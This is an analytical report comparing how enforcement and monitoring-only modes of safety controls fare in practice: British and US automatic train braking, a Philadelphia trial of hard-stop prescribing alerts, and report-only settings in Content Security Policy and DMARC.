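The standard TPWS layout can stop a train within the overlap only at speeds up to about 75 mph, but British express trains run at up to 125 mph. Engineers later added extra loops at some signals on fast lines. Many signals that do not protect a junction have no TPWS. TPWS also cannot help if the signal wrongly shows a proceed light. RSSB describes a signalling failure at Cardiff in 2016 in which the driver noticed that the points ahead were set the wrong way and reacted. In the early years, some drivers also reset TPWS after it had stopped them and carried on without calling the signaller, so the system served only as a warning.

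According to Hansard (2000), ministers laid before Parliament the regulations requiring TPWS on August 10, 1999, eight weeks before the Ladbroke Grove crash. The crash reopened the argument about whether TPWS was good enough. Railway Gazette reported that John Prescott, the deputy prime minister, asked the engineer Sir David Davies for a national strategy, and that Cullen would hold a joint inquiry on train protection with Professor John Uff, who had investigated Southall.

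The joint inquiry pointed out weaknesses in TPWS but said that installation, due to finish in 2003, should continue, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *Rail inquiry* reported. It also called for full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h (100 mph), according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. The industry finished TPWS roughly on time. It did not fit full ATP on all those routes by 2008, and the government never made the regulation that would have required it. ORR, the rail regulator, describes all 28 of the inquiries' recommendations on train protection as "closed or addressed", but the railway evidently did not carry out every one as written.

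Ian Maxwell, the regulator's head of train control systems, writes in a blog post that TPWS, which he treats as separate from the inquiry's other recommendations, had "a substantial effect on reducing risk" (Maxwell 2024). By the later 2000s, the industry estimated that the risk from SPADs was nearly 90% lower than in March 2001. The number of SPADs fell much less, from over 500 a year to over 300, but trains that passed a red signal now usually stopped before they could hit anything.

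The record of deaths is simpler and does not depend on a risk model. Between 1989 and 1999, SPADs led to fatal collisions at Purley, Bellgrove, Newton, Cowden, Watford, Southall and Ladbroke Grove, killing 55 people. There were no fatal SPAD collisions on the main line in the next 25 years. At the earlier rate there would have been about 16, so luck is not a plausible explanation. TPWS does not account for all of the improvement, because companies also improved driver training and moved or redesigned bad signals.

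The run ended in October 2024, when two trains collided at Talerddig in Wales and a passenger died. The line had full automatic protection and the brakes came on, but the train slid past its stopping point on slippery rails.

### Twelve years to meet a seven-year deadline

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order anyone to act, first recommended automatic braking after a head-on collision at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. It repeated the recommendation for nearly four decades. The modern version, positive train control (PTC), has to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering work zones and trains running through switches set the wrong way.

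On September 12, 2008, a commuter train driver who had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train. Twenty-five people died. Within weeks, Congress passed a law requiring positive train control (PTC) by December 31, 2015, on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous chemicals.

Most railroads missed the deadline. They had to design systems that would work on one another's tracks, find radio frequencies and put up thousands of antennas. The federal approval process for the antennas delayed construction by about a year. Some railroads had also started slowly. In 2015 several large railroads announced that they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals on the affected lines when the deadline arrived, because running trains there without PTC would be illegal. That October, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. Railroads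 that had installed their equipment and met certain other conditions by then could take until the end of 2020 to get it working. On December 29, 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 route miles where it was required.

Legal obligation produced a national system in twelve years, after forty years of recommendations had produced only trials and a few partial systems. The original deadline was probably unrealistic for the whole industry, although Amtrak had PTC running on most of its own track between Washington and Boston by the end of 2015. The second deadline was better designed because Congress set intermediate requirements for equipment, radio spectrum and training, which let regulators see which railroads were falling behind before the final date. In 2015, the only serious penalty for missing the deadline would have stranded commuters,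 and the railroads could see that Congress would not let that happen.

The delay had victims. Three accidents between the first deadline and the last killed eight people in circumstances PTC is meant to prevent:

- In June 2016 two freight trains collided head-on near Panhandle, Texas, after one passed a red signal. Three crew members died.
- In December 2017 an Amtrak train took a 30 mph curve at nearly 80 mph near DuPont, Washington, on the first day of service on a new route. Three passengers died. The track had PTC equipment that was not yet in use.
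- In February 2018 an Amtrak train ran into a siding at Cayce, South Carolina, and hit a parked freight train. Two crew members died. The signals were off so that workers could upgrade them for PTC.

The count of eight deaths understates the harm from the extensions because it leaves out injuries. But enforcing the 2015 deadline would also have led to deaths, since many stranded passengers would have driven, which is far more dangerous per mile than taking the train. Congress could have prevented some of the harm by barring operators from opening new passenger routes until PTC was working on them.

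### Would the money have saved more lives elsewhere?

By the usual cost-benefit measure, positive train control (PTC), which brakes trains automatically, costs more than it is worth. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated its costs at about twenty times its benefits. Railroads and commuter agencies eventually spent around $15 billion on it. The National Transportation Safety Board counts more than 300 deaths since 1969 that PTC could have prevented, or about six a year. If it prevents that many each year for 20 years, installation alone comes to $125 million per death prevented.

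TPWS cost around half a billion pounds. If SPAD collisions had continued to kill people at the 1989 to 1999 rate, about 125 more people would have died over 25 years, which works out at £4 million per death prevented. But more than half of the deaths in those eleven years happened in one crash, at Ladbroke Grove, and excluding it raises the figure to about £9 million.

| System | Cost per death prevented | Official value of preventing a death at the time |
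|---|---|---|
| ATP across Britain (1994 forecast) | £14 million | £1–3 million |
| TPWS (rough estimate in hindsight) | £4–9 million | £1–3 million |
| PTC in the United States (rough estimate) | $125 million | about $12 million |

These estimates are crude because they ignore injuries, wreckage and maintenance, and the TPWS row attributes every avoided death to the system. Still, none of the three looks like good value, and PTC looks much the worst. PTC also does nothing to prevent the deaths of the around 800 people a year who die on American railroads at road crossings or while trespassing.

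There are two good replies. First, the savings would probably not have gone to anything safer. When the British government dropped national ATP, nobody gave the money to road safety, and American freight railroads could have paid theirs to shareholders. Second, a calculation based on past deaths is unreliable when a single accident can double the total. An analyst in early 1999 would have seen 24 deaths in ten years and could not have known that 31 more were coming.

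Neither reply brings PTC close to break-even, so the case for it must rest on the political judgment that passengers are entitled to more protection than drivers or trespassers. The case for TPWS is more evenly balanced, because it gave less protection than ATP but Britain had it working within about four years of the regulations, while the more ambitious American system took twelve.

The cost-benefit argument also has little to do with what went wrong at SN109. British Rail's £14 million figure was for protecting the entire network. Sending a few people to look at a signal that drivers had passed at red eight times, and telling new drivers about it, would have cost almost nothing.

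## Hospital prescribing alerts: a trial of blocking against warning

Automatic brakes rarely stop a train by mistake, and a mistaken stop can do less harm than software that blocks a prescription the patient needs. In 2006 two Philadelphia hospitals began a randomized trial of software that blocked risky prescriptions. It stopped far more risky orders than the hospitals' usual warning did, but it also delayed treatment for four patients, and an ethics board ended the trial early.

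### How the software checks an order

Hospital doctors usually order drugs on a computer. The software checks each new order against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies, and in some systems against test results such as kidney function. It shows an alert when it finds a combination that its database lists as dangerous. A soft stop is an alert that the doctor can dismiss, sometimes after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order, although some let the doctor continue after consulting a pharmacist or a specialist, as *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains. A soft stop works much like the approval prompts that coding agents show their users.

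American hospitals adopted these alerts quickly because the government paid them to. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that the share of hospitals with a certified electronic record system rose from 59% to 97% between 2013 and 2014. To receive the payments, hospitals had to keep drug-interaction and allergy checks switched on. Most bought the checks from vendors, and the purchased checks suited local patients less well than the systems a few leading hospitals had built for themselves.

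The result was many alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a large academic health system where alerts interrupted inpatient staff 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of their time, or just under five seconds per alert.

### Overrides are common and often correct

An override is a user's decision to proceed past a warning. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode about 80% of drug-interaction alerts. A smaller analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%. The individual studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues pooled had rates from 55% to 96%, so neither average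 is much use for predicting the rate at a particular hospital.

Many of these overrides are clinically appropriate. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The two reasons they gave most often were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did, they followed the alert's advice even though the log counted an override.

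Stated reasons for overriding alerts are weak evidence, though. At US Veterans Affairs medical centers, the software required a reason for overriding the most serious interaction alerts, but in 53% of cases the recorded entry was "no reason provided".

A better test is to have experts review the patient's record and judge whether the override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of overrides. For allergy alerts, experts judged between 63% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, the range was 0% to 95%. That range is so wide that the studies must differ in which alerts the software showed, how strictly reviewers judged the overrides, or both.

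In 2017 and 2018, doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode all 37,100 alerts that suggested a lower dose or another dose change for patients with kidney problems. According to EHRIntelligence, researchers judged only 12.5% of the alerts appropriate, but judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate. The 100% override rate therefore mostly reflected bad alerts. Even so, if the other 9.5% of overrides were mistakes, the alerts did not prevent any of those roughly 3,500 mistakes.

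In one study of intensive-care patients, reviewers judged about four in five alert overrides appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug.

### A near-hard stop for warfarin

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (often sold as Bactrim) is an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the trial, called this one of the "very, very few" drug interactions that had been shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system. That made it a much better candidate for blocking than most combinations that set off alerts.

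Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe the trial, which they and five colleagues had published the year before. The hospitals' standard practice was for a pharmacist to phone any clinician who prescribed the two drugs together and warn of the bleeding risk. Some clinicians still prescribed them together. In the trial, half the clinicians continued to get the phone calls. When clinicians in the other half ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, the system showed a pop-up window and blocked the order.

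The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because it had two exceptions. A clinician could place the order by phoning the pharmacy, or enter in the window that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians used the second exception for only seven alerts.

The main outcome was whether the clinician reordered the drug within ten minutes. Not reordering it counted as the desired response. In the phone-call group, the researchers counted the orders that would have triggered the alert, much as a software team does when it runs a control in shadow mode.

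| | Blocking alert | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians with at least one alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 (not shown to the clinician) |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The groups add up to 1,971 clinicians (the journal abstract gives 1,981), most of them doctors in training. Only 100 clinicians ordered the combination, so the effective sample was much smaller.

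The effect was still large after the researchers adjusted for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person, with an odds ratio of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). The odds of reordering the drug fell by 88%, although Strom and Schinnar describe this as clinicians being 88% less likely to reorder it. The share of alerts followed by a reorder fell by only about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%.

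The ten-minute limit may have exaggerated the block's advantage. If a pharmacist phoned half an hour after the order and persuaded the clinician to change it, the trial would have counted that call as a failure. The block's effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. The reason for the decline is unclear, but clinicians may have learned the exceptions or become as used to the new window as they were to the old ones.

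The trial compared a block with a phone call, so it does not directly show that a block works better than a dismissible pop-up. But AHRQ describes another randomized trial in which soft stops did not reduce prescriptions of drugs that interact with warfarin.

### Why the ethics board stopped the trial

The university's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it was so sure the block would work that it thought leaving half the clinicians without one might be unethical. It eventually agreed on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended effects.

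Those checks found four patients whose treatment the block had disrupted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. In the patients' records, the researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board still judged the delays serious enough to end the trial after about six of its planned seven months.

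Four patients out of 52 is about 8%, and with so few patients the true rate could be between roughly 2% and 19%. Even the low end is high for a control that hospitals might apply to thousands of people. The trial's main measure also hid the problem, because a doctor who gave up on an urgently needed drug would have counted as a desired response.

The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. It allowed an exception when a patient urgently needed the antibiotic, and told clinicians ordering the antibiotic to contact the pharmacy. But when clinicians ordered warfarin, it only told them to stop the antibiotic, and did not explain how to get both drugs for a patient who needed them. Two of the four delays were in warfarin treatment.

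The trial can't settle whether blocking did more good than harm. The break-even rule from the first section requires comparing the harm from wrong blocks with the harm that correct blocks prevented, and the researchers looked for the first but did not measure the second. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that somebody would need to go through the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled. Preventing a single serious bleed might well have outweighed four delays that did no detectable damage. The board's job was to protect patients from the experiment, so it reasonably acted on the harm it could see, but a hospital deciding on a permanent policy should also count the harm that blocking prevents.

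After the trial, the two hospitals went back to relying on pharmacists' calls. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons, as with some HIV patients.

### What later reviews say about hard stops

Most of the hard stops studied elsewhere improved the delivery of care, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, which reports on a Yale team's review of 32 articles. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops directly. Hard stops did better in three and no differently in the fourth, which was on renewing orders for patient restraints. None of the studies compared how often the two kinds of alert led to patient harm, which is the main question the Penn trial raised.

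One of the best results comes from cancer care. Chemotherapy can reactivate hepatitis B, so doctors should test for the virus first. In a study that AHRQ cites, 99.3% of patients were screened with a hard stop in place, against 40.2% without it. The hard stop was also associated with fewer severe flare-ups of liver disease. This block is easier to get right than the one at Penn because the doctor can satisfy it by ordering a test, whereas the warfarin alert required the doctor to abandon a drug or go through the pharmacy.

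Narrow scope is probably the most important design choice. If very few drug interactions have been shown to matter, as Strom said, very few are good candidates for a block. Clinicians may also accept blocks more readily when they are rare. The Yale team found a study in which clinicians readily accepted hard stops, probably because they seldom saw them.

Exceptions need to be quick because a patient may be waiting for the drug. Penn's main exception was deliberately inconvenient, which discouraged careless overrides but also made it harder to get the drug to patients who needed it. A hospital can still require a pharmacist's approval but make it fast, for example by having the alert page the pharmacist on duty and setting a time limit for the reply.

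If a block is too awkward, people get around it. In one study in the Yale review, clinicians avoided a chemotherapy note template because it contained hard stops. In another, researchers suspected that clinicians were entering false data to avoid triggering a stop. False data can be worse than an honest override because it leaves the hospital with a wrong record as well as a risky order. *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), from the medication-safety organization ISMP, recommends including physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to make workarounds less likely.

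Finally, someone has to monitor the block. The Penn researchers found the delays only because they checked patients' records every month. A log of blocked orders would have shown 111 apparent successes. In the eight studies of alert management that AHRQ summarizes, every hospital had a committee overseeing its alerts, but only half the studies mentioned using data on how often alerts appeared and how often staff overrode them. Even those data would not reveal a patient who went three days without warfarin.

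### Should most alerts stay warnings?

The case for leaving most drug-interaction alerts as warnings is strong. The doctor often has information the software lacks, such as that the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble. A wrong block can leave a patient without treatment for days, while a wrong warning takes up only a few seconds. It is also unclear whether the alerts help patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients and found that the alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. A hospital has little reason to enforce a rule that has no proven benefit as a warning.

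That last step is weak because doctors ignore most of these warnings, so a disappointing result for a warning doesn't show that a block on the same combination would fail. The estimate is also imprecise, compatible with anything from 44% lower odds of a harmful interaction to 34% higher odds. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, which covers 69 studies of many kinds of alert, is more positive and found that most studies measuring patient outcomes reported a benefit. It also shows that warnings can do harm. Surgical-site infections rose after one hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

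The main objection to relying on warnings is that people start to ignore them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that matter. British train drivers had the same problem with a warning horn that they cancelled many times a day. Hospitals call it alert fatigue. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. AHRQ rated the strength of evidence that these alert systems cause alert fatigue as very low, and Ray and Wilson (2026) note that researchers have no clear criteria for deciding when it is present. A high override rate alone can't establish it, because doctors paying full attention would also override most alerts if most were wrong.

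Hospitals can improve their alerts without blocking more orders. AHRQ reports that when two commercial systems were compared on the same patients, the one that took account of each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was better at catching real problems. Two other studies cut back or removed allergy alerts for penicillin-type antibiotics and found no significant increase in allergic reactions, although AHRQ considers that evidence very weak. For most of the alerts that doctors now dismiss, improving or deleting the warning is probably a better first step than turning it into a block. The exceptions are the few drug combinations that are nearly always dangerous, in hospitals that can afford to have a pharmacist answer the phone.

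## Report-only settings in web and e-mail security

Websites and e-mail domains publish some of their security settings, so anyone can count them, whereas hospitals keep their alert settings private and researchers have to ask for them one hospital at a time. Content Security Policy limits the code that a web page may run, and DMARC tells mail servers what to do with forged messages. Both standards include a monitoring-only mode. One research team followed the same 10,000 websites for seven years and found that more than half of those that tested Content Security Policy in this mode never went on to enforce any policy.

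### How Content Security Policy works

Most web pages contain scripts, small programs that the visitor's browser runs. In cross-site scripting, an attacker adds a script to a page, for example through a comment box that doesn't filter what people type. The browser can't distinguish this script from the site's own, so it runs both with the same permissions. The attacker can then steal the visitor's login, change what the page shows or order a bank transfer in the visitor's name.

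Content Security Policy dates from 2010 and lets a site give the browser a list of approved sources. The site sends the list in a header, a line of instructions that travels with the page. This header approves scripts from the site itself and from one advertising company:

`Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' ads.example`

The browser refuses scripts from anywhere else. It also refuses inline scripts, which sit in the page itself instead of in a separate file, because attackers often inject code that way. But many ordinary sites rely on inline scripts too. A site can allow them all by adding the keyword `unsafe-inline`, but this also allows an attacker's inline scripts. A nonce is safer because an attacker can't guess it. The server generates this random value each time it sends the page and attaches it to its own scripts.

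If the site changes the header's name to `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only`, the browser runs everything and sends a report of each violation to an address the site chooses. Developers can therefore test a policy on real visitors and switch to enforcement by editing one line. They can also send both headers at once, enforcing one policy while they test a stricter one.

### From report-only to enforcement, 2012 to 2018

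*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) reported the first very large count, based on a Google index of about 106 billion pages. Hundreds of thousands of small online shops sent the same policy because they used the same software, so the researchers counted each distinct policy once. Of the 26,011 distinct policies, 9.96% were report-only and the rest were enforced.

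Users of the standard seem to move readily to enforcement, but most of the sites that had switched were enforcing policies that did little to stop injected scripts. The researchers could bypass 94.68% of the enforced policies meant to stop such scripts. Most of those policies (87.63%) allowed inline scripts. Even among the 2,437 policies without such an obvious hole, the researchers could bypass 51%, usually because the approved list included a large domain that also hosted something an attacker could misuse.

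A single count also can't show how sites arrived at their current settings. *Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed the histories of 10,000 popular sites from old web pages and headers saved by the Internet Archive. Between 2012 and 2018, 449 of the sites used report-only mode to test restrictions on content.

| What the site did afterward, up to the end of 2018 | Sites | Share |
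|---|---|---|
| Never enforced any policy | 233 | 52% |
| Enforced a policy, but only for other purposes | 86 | 19% |
| Enforced a policy that restricted content | 130 | 29% |

The paper gives inconsistent counts for the first row. Its introduction gives 251 sites, or 56%, but only 233 fits the other rows. The higher figure is the one that has spread, including to *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026), a study of a newer browser defense.

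Both figures probably overstate how many sites never move from testing to enforcement. Use of the standard was growing quickly, and a site that began testing in November 2018 had only a few weeks to enforce a policy before the study ended.

However, the 130 apparent successes include many weak policies. At the end of 2018, almost 90% of the enforced content policies in the sample allowed inline scripts. If the 130 were typical, only about 13 of the original 449 sites ended up with a policy that would stop an ordinary injected script. Sites that test first may be more careful than average, so the real number could be higher.

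Of the 1,233 sites that enforced a policy for at least a day, only 216 had first tested a content policy in report-only mode. Roth and colleagues suspect that skipping this test is one of the main reasons enforced policies are so loose. Developers who can't see in advance what a strict policy would break have good reason to write one loose enough to avoid breaking anything.

### How Airbnb and GitHub got there

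Airbnb took 40 months to get from its first test to a lasting restriction. It started in report-only mode in November 2014 with 17 approved sources and had 21 by the following March. It then dropped the list and approved any source with an encrypted connection, which an attacker can set up for free. Airbnb began enforcing this version in May 2015, switched it off after eight days and restored it two weeks later.

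Over the next two and a half years, Airbnb changed the policy 222 times, mostly to keep up with its own inline scripts, but still allowed outside scripts from any source. In January 2018 it introduced a policy that limited the sources, withdrew it after three days, and introduced a lasting version in March. A count of policies in 2016 would have recorded Airbnb as enforcing one, even though it did not yet limit where outside scripts came from.

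The code-sharing site GitHub had a much easier time because it changed its website to suit the policy. It never allowed inline scripts. It stopped using Google Analytics, moved its files to its own addresses and eventually accepted scripts from only one of them. These changes left few outside scripts that the policy could block by mistake.

Other sites stopped enforcing their policies. ResearchGate, a network for scientists, made 29 attempts at an enforced policy. In September 2018 it returned to report-only mode, and eleven weeks later it dropped the policy. Of the 1,233 sites that had ever enforced a policy, about one in six no longer did in the last month of the study.

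Dropping a policy after a test can be the right decision. Roth and colleagues describe some of these sites as failing gracefully, because they learned before any visitor was affected that a content policy would break their pages. Of the 86 sites that ended up enforcing a policy only for purposes other than restricting content, 79 had already tested those other parts in report-only mode, so they kept what worked and left out the content restrictions.

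Of the 86, 78 kept rules for secure connections, which cause far fewer problems for sites. When a page tries to load a file over an unencrypted connection, the most popular of these rules, `upgrade-insecure-requests`, makes the browser correct the address and load the file securely instead of blocking it. In the study, 251 sites adopted this rule while moving to encrypted connections. Within the next month, 77 of them still had unencrypted links, but their pages could keep working. When a control is wrong, correcting an action does much less harm than blocking it, so under the break-even rule a site can enforce `upgrade-insecure-requests` with little testing.

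### The counts in 2026

The newest large count is Helme (2026), *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*. Scott Helme's program requested the home pages of the million most popular sites and got answers from 819,002. Of these, 170,057 sent an enforced policy and 9,979 sent a report-only one. In August 2015 the numbers were 1,365 and 211. The number of report-only policies per 100 enforced ones therefore fell from about 15 to about 6. Helme runs a company that collects violation reports for websites, but he publishes the underlying data.

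The policies are still weak. According to the Web Almanac's *Security* chapter for 2025, the share of sites with an enforced policy rose from 18.5% to 21.9% in a year, but 92% of the policies with rules for scripts contained `unsafe-inline`. Browsers ignore that keyword if the policy also has a nonce, as about 20% do, so roughly 70% or more of these policies let injected inline scripts run.

Few sites check what their policies do, either. Only 4.8% of the enforced policies in Helme's count give an address for violation reports. The other sites have no automatic record of wrong blocks and rely on visitors to complain. A web shop usually has nobody looking for customers who couldn't pay, whereas researchers in the Philadelphia trial checked every month for patients who went without a drug.

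### What developers say

In *12 Angry Developers*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 people who had worked on these policies and watched them write one for a small note-taking site, in which the researchers had deliberately included inline scripts and other obstacles. They studied weak and abandoned policies generally, so the answers explain why developers avoid strict enforcement, but only indirectly why a site stays in report-only mode.

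Ten of the 12 blamed a lack of time, money or both. Half said that companies treat security as a secondary goal. The work is expensive because it usually means rewriting an existing site. Five mentioned old code, and four mentioned outside services such as advertising, which can load further scripts from sources the developer doesn't know about. The list of allowed sources can therefore go out of date within days.

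The violation reports helped less than one might expect. Five developers complained of false positives, which often come from browser extensions that insert their own code into every page a person visits. Such reports are of little use in predicting whether enforcement would break the site. Four said that the reports lacked the detail they needed to find the offending code, and four described floods of reports. One developer said that a mistaken policy had produced hundreds of errors per page and overwhelmed the company's own reporting server. A monitoring mode is meant to make the switch to enforcement easier, but thousands of logged violations make enforcement look risky.

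Developers also fear breaking the site. One pointed out how easy it is to forget a payment method that appears on only one page. A shop notices quickly when customers can't pay, but if an attacker steals a visitor's login, the visitor suffers the harm and may never find out which site was responsible.

Some developers adopt a policy for reasons that push them toward a weak one. Four of the 12 were responding to a security test or a consultant, and the researchers note that some online scanners check only whether a policy exists. An enforced policy that allows everything passes such a scan without annoying customers. Report-only mode may not satisfy anyone, which could partly explain why it is so much rarer than weak enforcement.

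The interview study had only twelve volunteers, so it can't show how common any of these problems is, but other evidence is consistent with its findings. *Content Security Policy* (Stock and Steffens, 2021) reports that when researchers wrote to site operators about a related weakness, one replied that the policy had been on the company's roadmap since the previous August, but that the company had run into "some trouble" enabling it. In the interview study, two developers who had worked on the policy from the beginning met far fewer obstacles.

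Browser makers occasionally make the decision for developers. Sites can mark a cookie, the small file that keeps a visitor logged in, so that browsers don't send it with most requests that start on other sites. Browsers eventually began treating unmarked cookies the same way by default. *Fetch Me If You Can* cites a study of 500,000 sites in which only 18.94% had marked cookies themselves by March 2021, so the default protects many of the rest. Browser makers can't do the same for Content Security Policy, because they don't know which scripts each site needs.

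### How DMARC works

E-mail lets senders write any address in the "From" line, and criminals use this to impersonate banks and tax offices. Two standards, SPF and DKIM, help receivers check where a message came from. With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature. Under DMARC, a later standard, a message passes if at least one of these checks succeeds for the domain in the "From" address, which is the one the reader sees.

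The domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail:

- `none` asks the receiver to take no special action.
- `quarantine` asks it to treat the message as suspicious, which usually means putting it in the spam folder.
- `reject` asks it to refuse the message.

Under any of these policies, the domain owner can ask receivers for reports on mail sent in its name. DMARC's monitoring mode is a policy of `none` with reports requested.

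Unlike a website's owner, a domain's owner depends on the receiver of an e-mail to block it. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, describes the policy as the owner's "preference", and the receiver makes the final decision. The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published this version in May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

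There is a real risk of blocking mail by mistake, since a company may forget that an outside firm sends its newsletters or payslips, and mailing lists often alter messages in ways that invalidate the signature. Administrators' biggest concern in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) was that these standards would block legitimate mail, including their own. The paper therefore recommends a testing mode like DMARC's. It also suggests that governments or large e-mail providers could require sensitive domains, such as banks', to publish these records. The US government had issued such a rule for its own agencies a month before the paper appeared, and two large providers introduced a much weaker one in 2024.

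### Ordering agencies to reject

The US Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01 to federal executive-branch agencies on October 16, 2017 (DHS, 2017). The directive gave agencies 90 days to publish a DMARC policy of at least `none`, with an address for reports, and one year to move to `reject` on all their main domains and every host that sent mail (CISA, *BOD 18-01*). It therefore allowed a monitoring period but set a deadline for ending it, much as Congress did with intermediate steps in its second railway deadline.

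The department also required agencies to add its cybersecurity center to the recipients of their DMARC reports and, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DHS Issues Binding Operational Directive on Enhancing Email and Web Security*, to send periodic updates on their progress. If an agency said it was not ready, the department could check that claim against the same data the agency had.

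Federal agencies adopted DMARC quickly. Agari, which sells DMARC services, found that 34% used it in November 2017 and 47% in December, according to eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*. Agari's founder later told the magazine that an "81 percent result" had exceeded the company's expectations. Adoption figures can include agencies with a policy of `none`, so these numbers are better evidence that agencies began using DMARC than that they reached `reject` on time.

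The agencies were also unusual from the start. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found any DMARC record on only 4.6% of the million most popular domains in 2017. Even allowing for agencies that may have rushed to comply in the first month, their starting figure of 34% was much higher.

### Rules that accept `none`

Since February 2024, Google has required anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to publish a DMARC record. Yahoo introduced a similar rule for bulk senders. Both companies accept a policy of `none`.

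A sender that ignores the rules may have its mail sent to spam or left undelivered. But a sender at `none` already meets the DMARC requirement, and moving to `reject` creates a new risk of losing legitimate mail. The move mainly benefits people who would otherwise receive forgeries, although the sender's reputation may gain too.

There is still a good case for the weaker rule, because Google and Yahoo were dealing with a huge range of senders, many of whom would have lost real mail by going straight to `reject`. Under `none`, domain owners can at least use the reports to find every service that sends mail for them, which they must do before they can safely block anything. Google and Yahoo got senders to start but let each one decide when to take the next step.

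The table shows how domains with a DMARC record were split among the three policies before and after the rules. The middle row comes from *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022), which scanned a broad set of registered domains instead of the most popular ones.

| Count | Domains covered | `none` | `quarantine` | `reject` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, 2017 | Most popular million | 78% | 10% | 12% |
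| *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, 2022 | Registered domains generally | 50% | 11% | 37% |
| Helme, June 2026 | Most popular million | 51% | 25% | 23% |

The last two rows do not establish that the 2024 rules had no effect or that `reject` became less popular. A broad set of registered domains includes many that nobody uses for e-mail, whose owners can publish `reject` without risking any mail. Some owners do publish mail rules for such domains. In a scan of 12.8 million domains, *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found that 10.4% of those without a mail server had an SPF record. Helme did not count DMARC before 2026, so that series has no earlier figure for comparison.

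The first and last rows are more comparable, although they use different rankings of popular sites. The number of domains at `quarantine` or `reject` rose from about 10,000 to 193,000, while the number at `none` rose from about 35,000 to 205,000. The share whose owners asked receivers to act against forgeries more than doubled, from 22% to 49%. Very few of these domains belong to US federal agencies, so many owners adopted an enforcing policy without a government order. This is a real objection to the idea that organizations leave monitoring mode only when forced. But some owners may have had customers or insurers who insisted on enforcement, and others may have started with a strict policy.

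Even a successful rule can raise the share of DMARC records set to `none`. Suppose 40 of 100 domains have records, 20 at `none` and 20 at `reject`. If a new rule leads another 20 to publish `none`, that share rises from 50% to 67%, although no domain has weakened its policy and 20 more owners can now get reports.

### What a count cannot show

The same problem affects every snapshot of a monitoring mode. If the total is roughly steady, then:

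sites in monitoring mode = sites starting each month × average months they stay

Helme's count of 9,979 report-only sites doesn't measure how long sites stay report-only. The count would be about the same if 830 sites started each month and stayed for a year, or if 280 started each month and stayed for three years. Sites can also leave the count by deleting their policy instead of enforcing it. And some sites with report-only policies already enforce one policy and are testing another. In 2018, for example, Flickr enforced a policy with nonces while it tested an additional setting in report-only mode.

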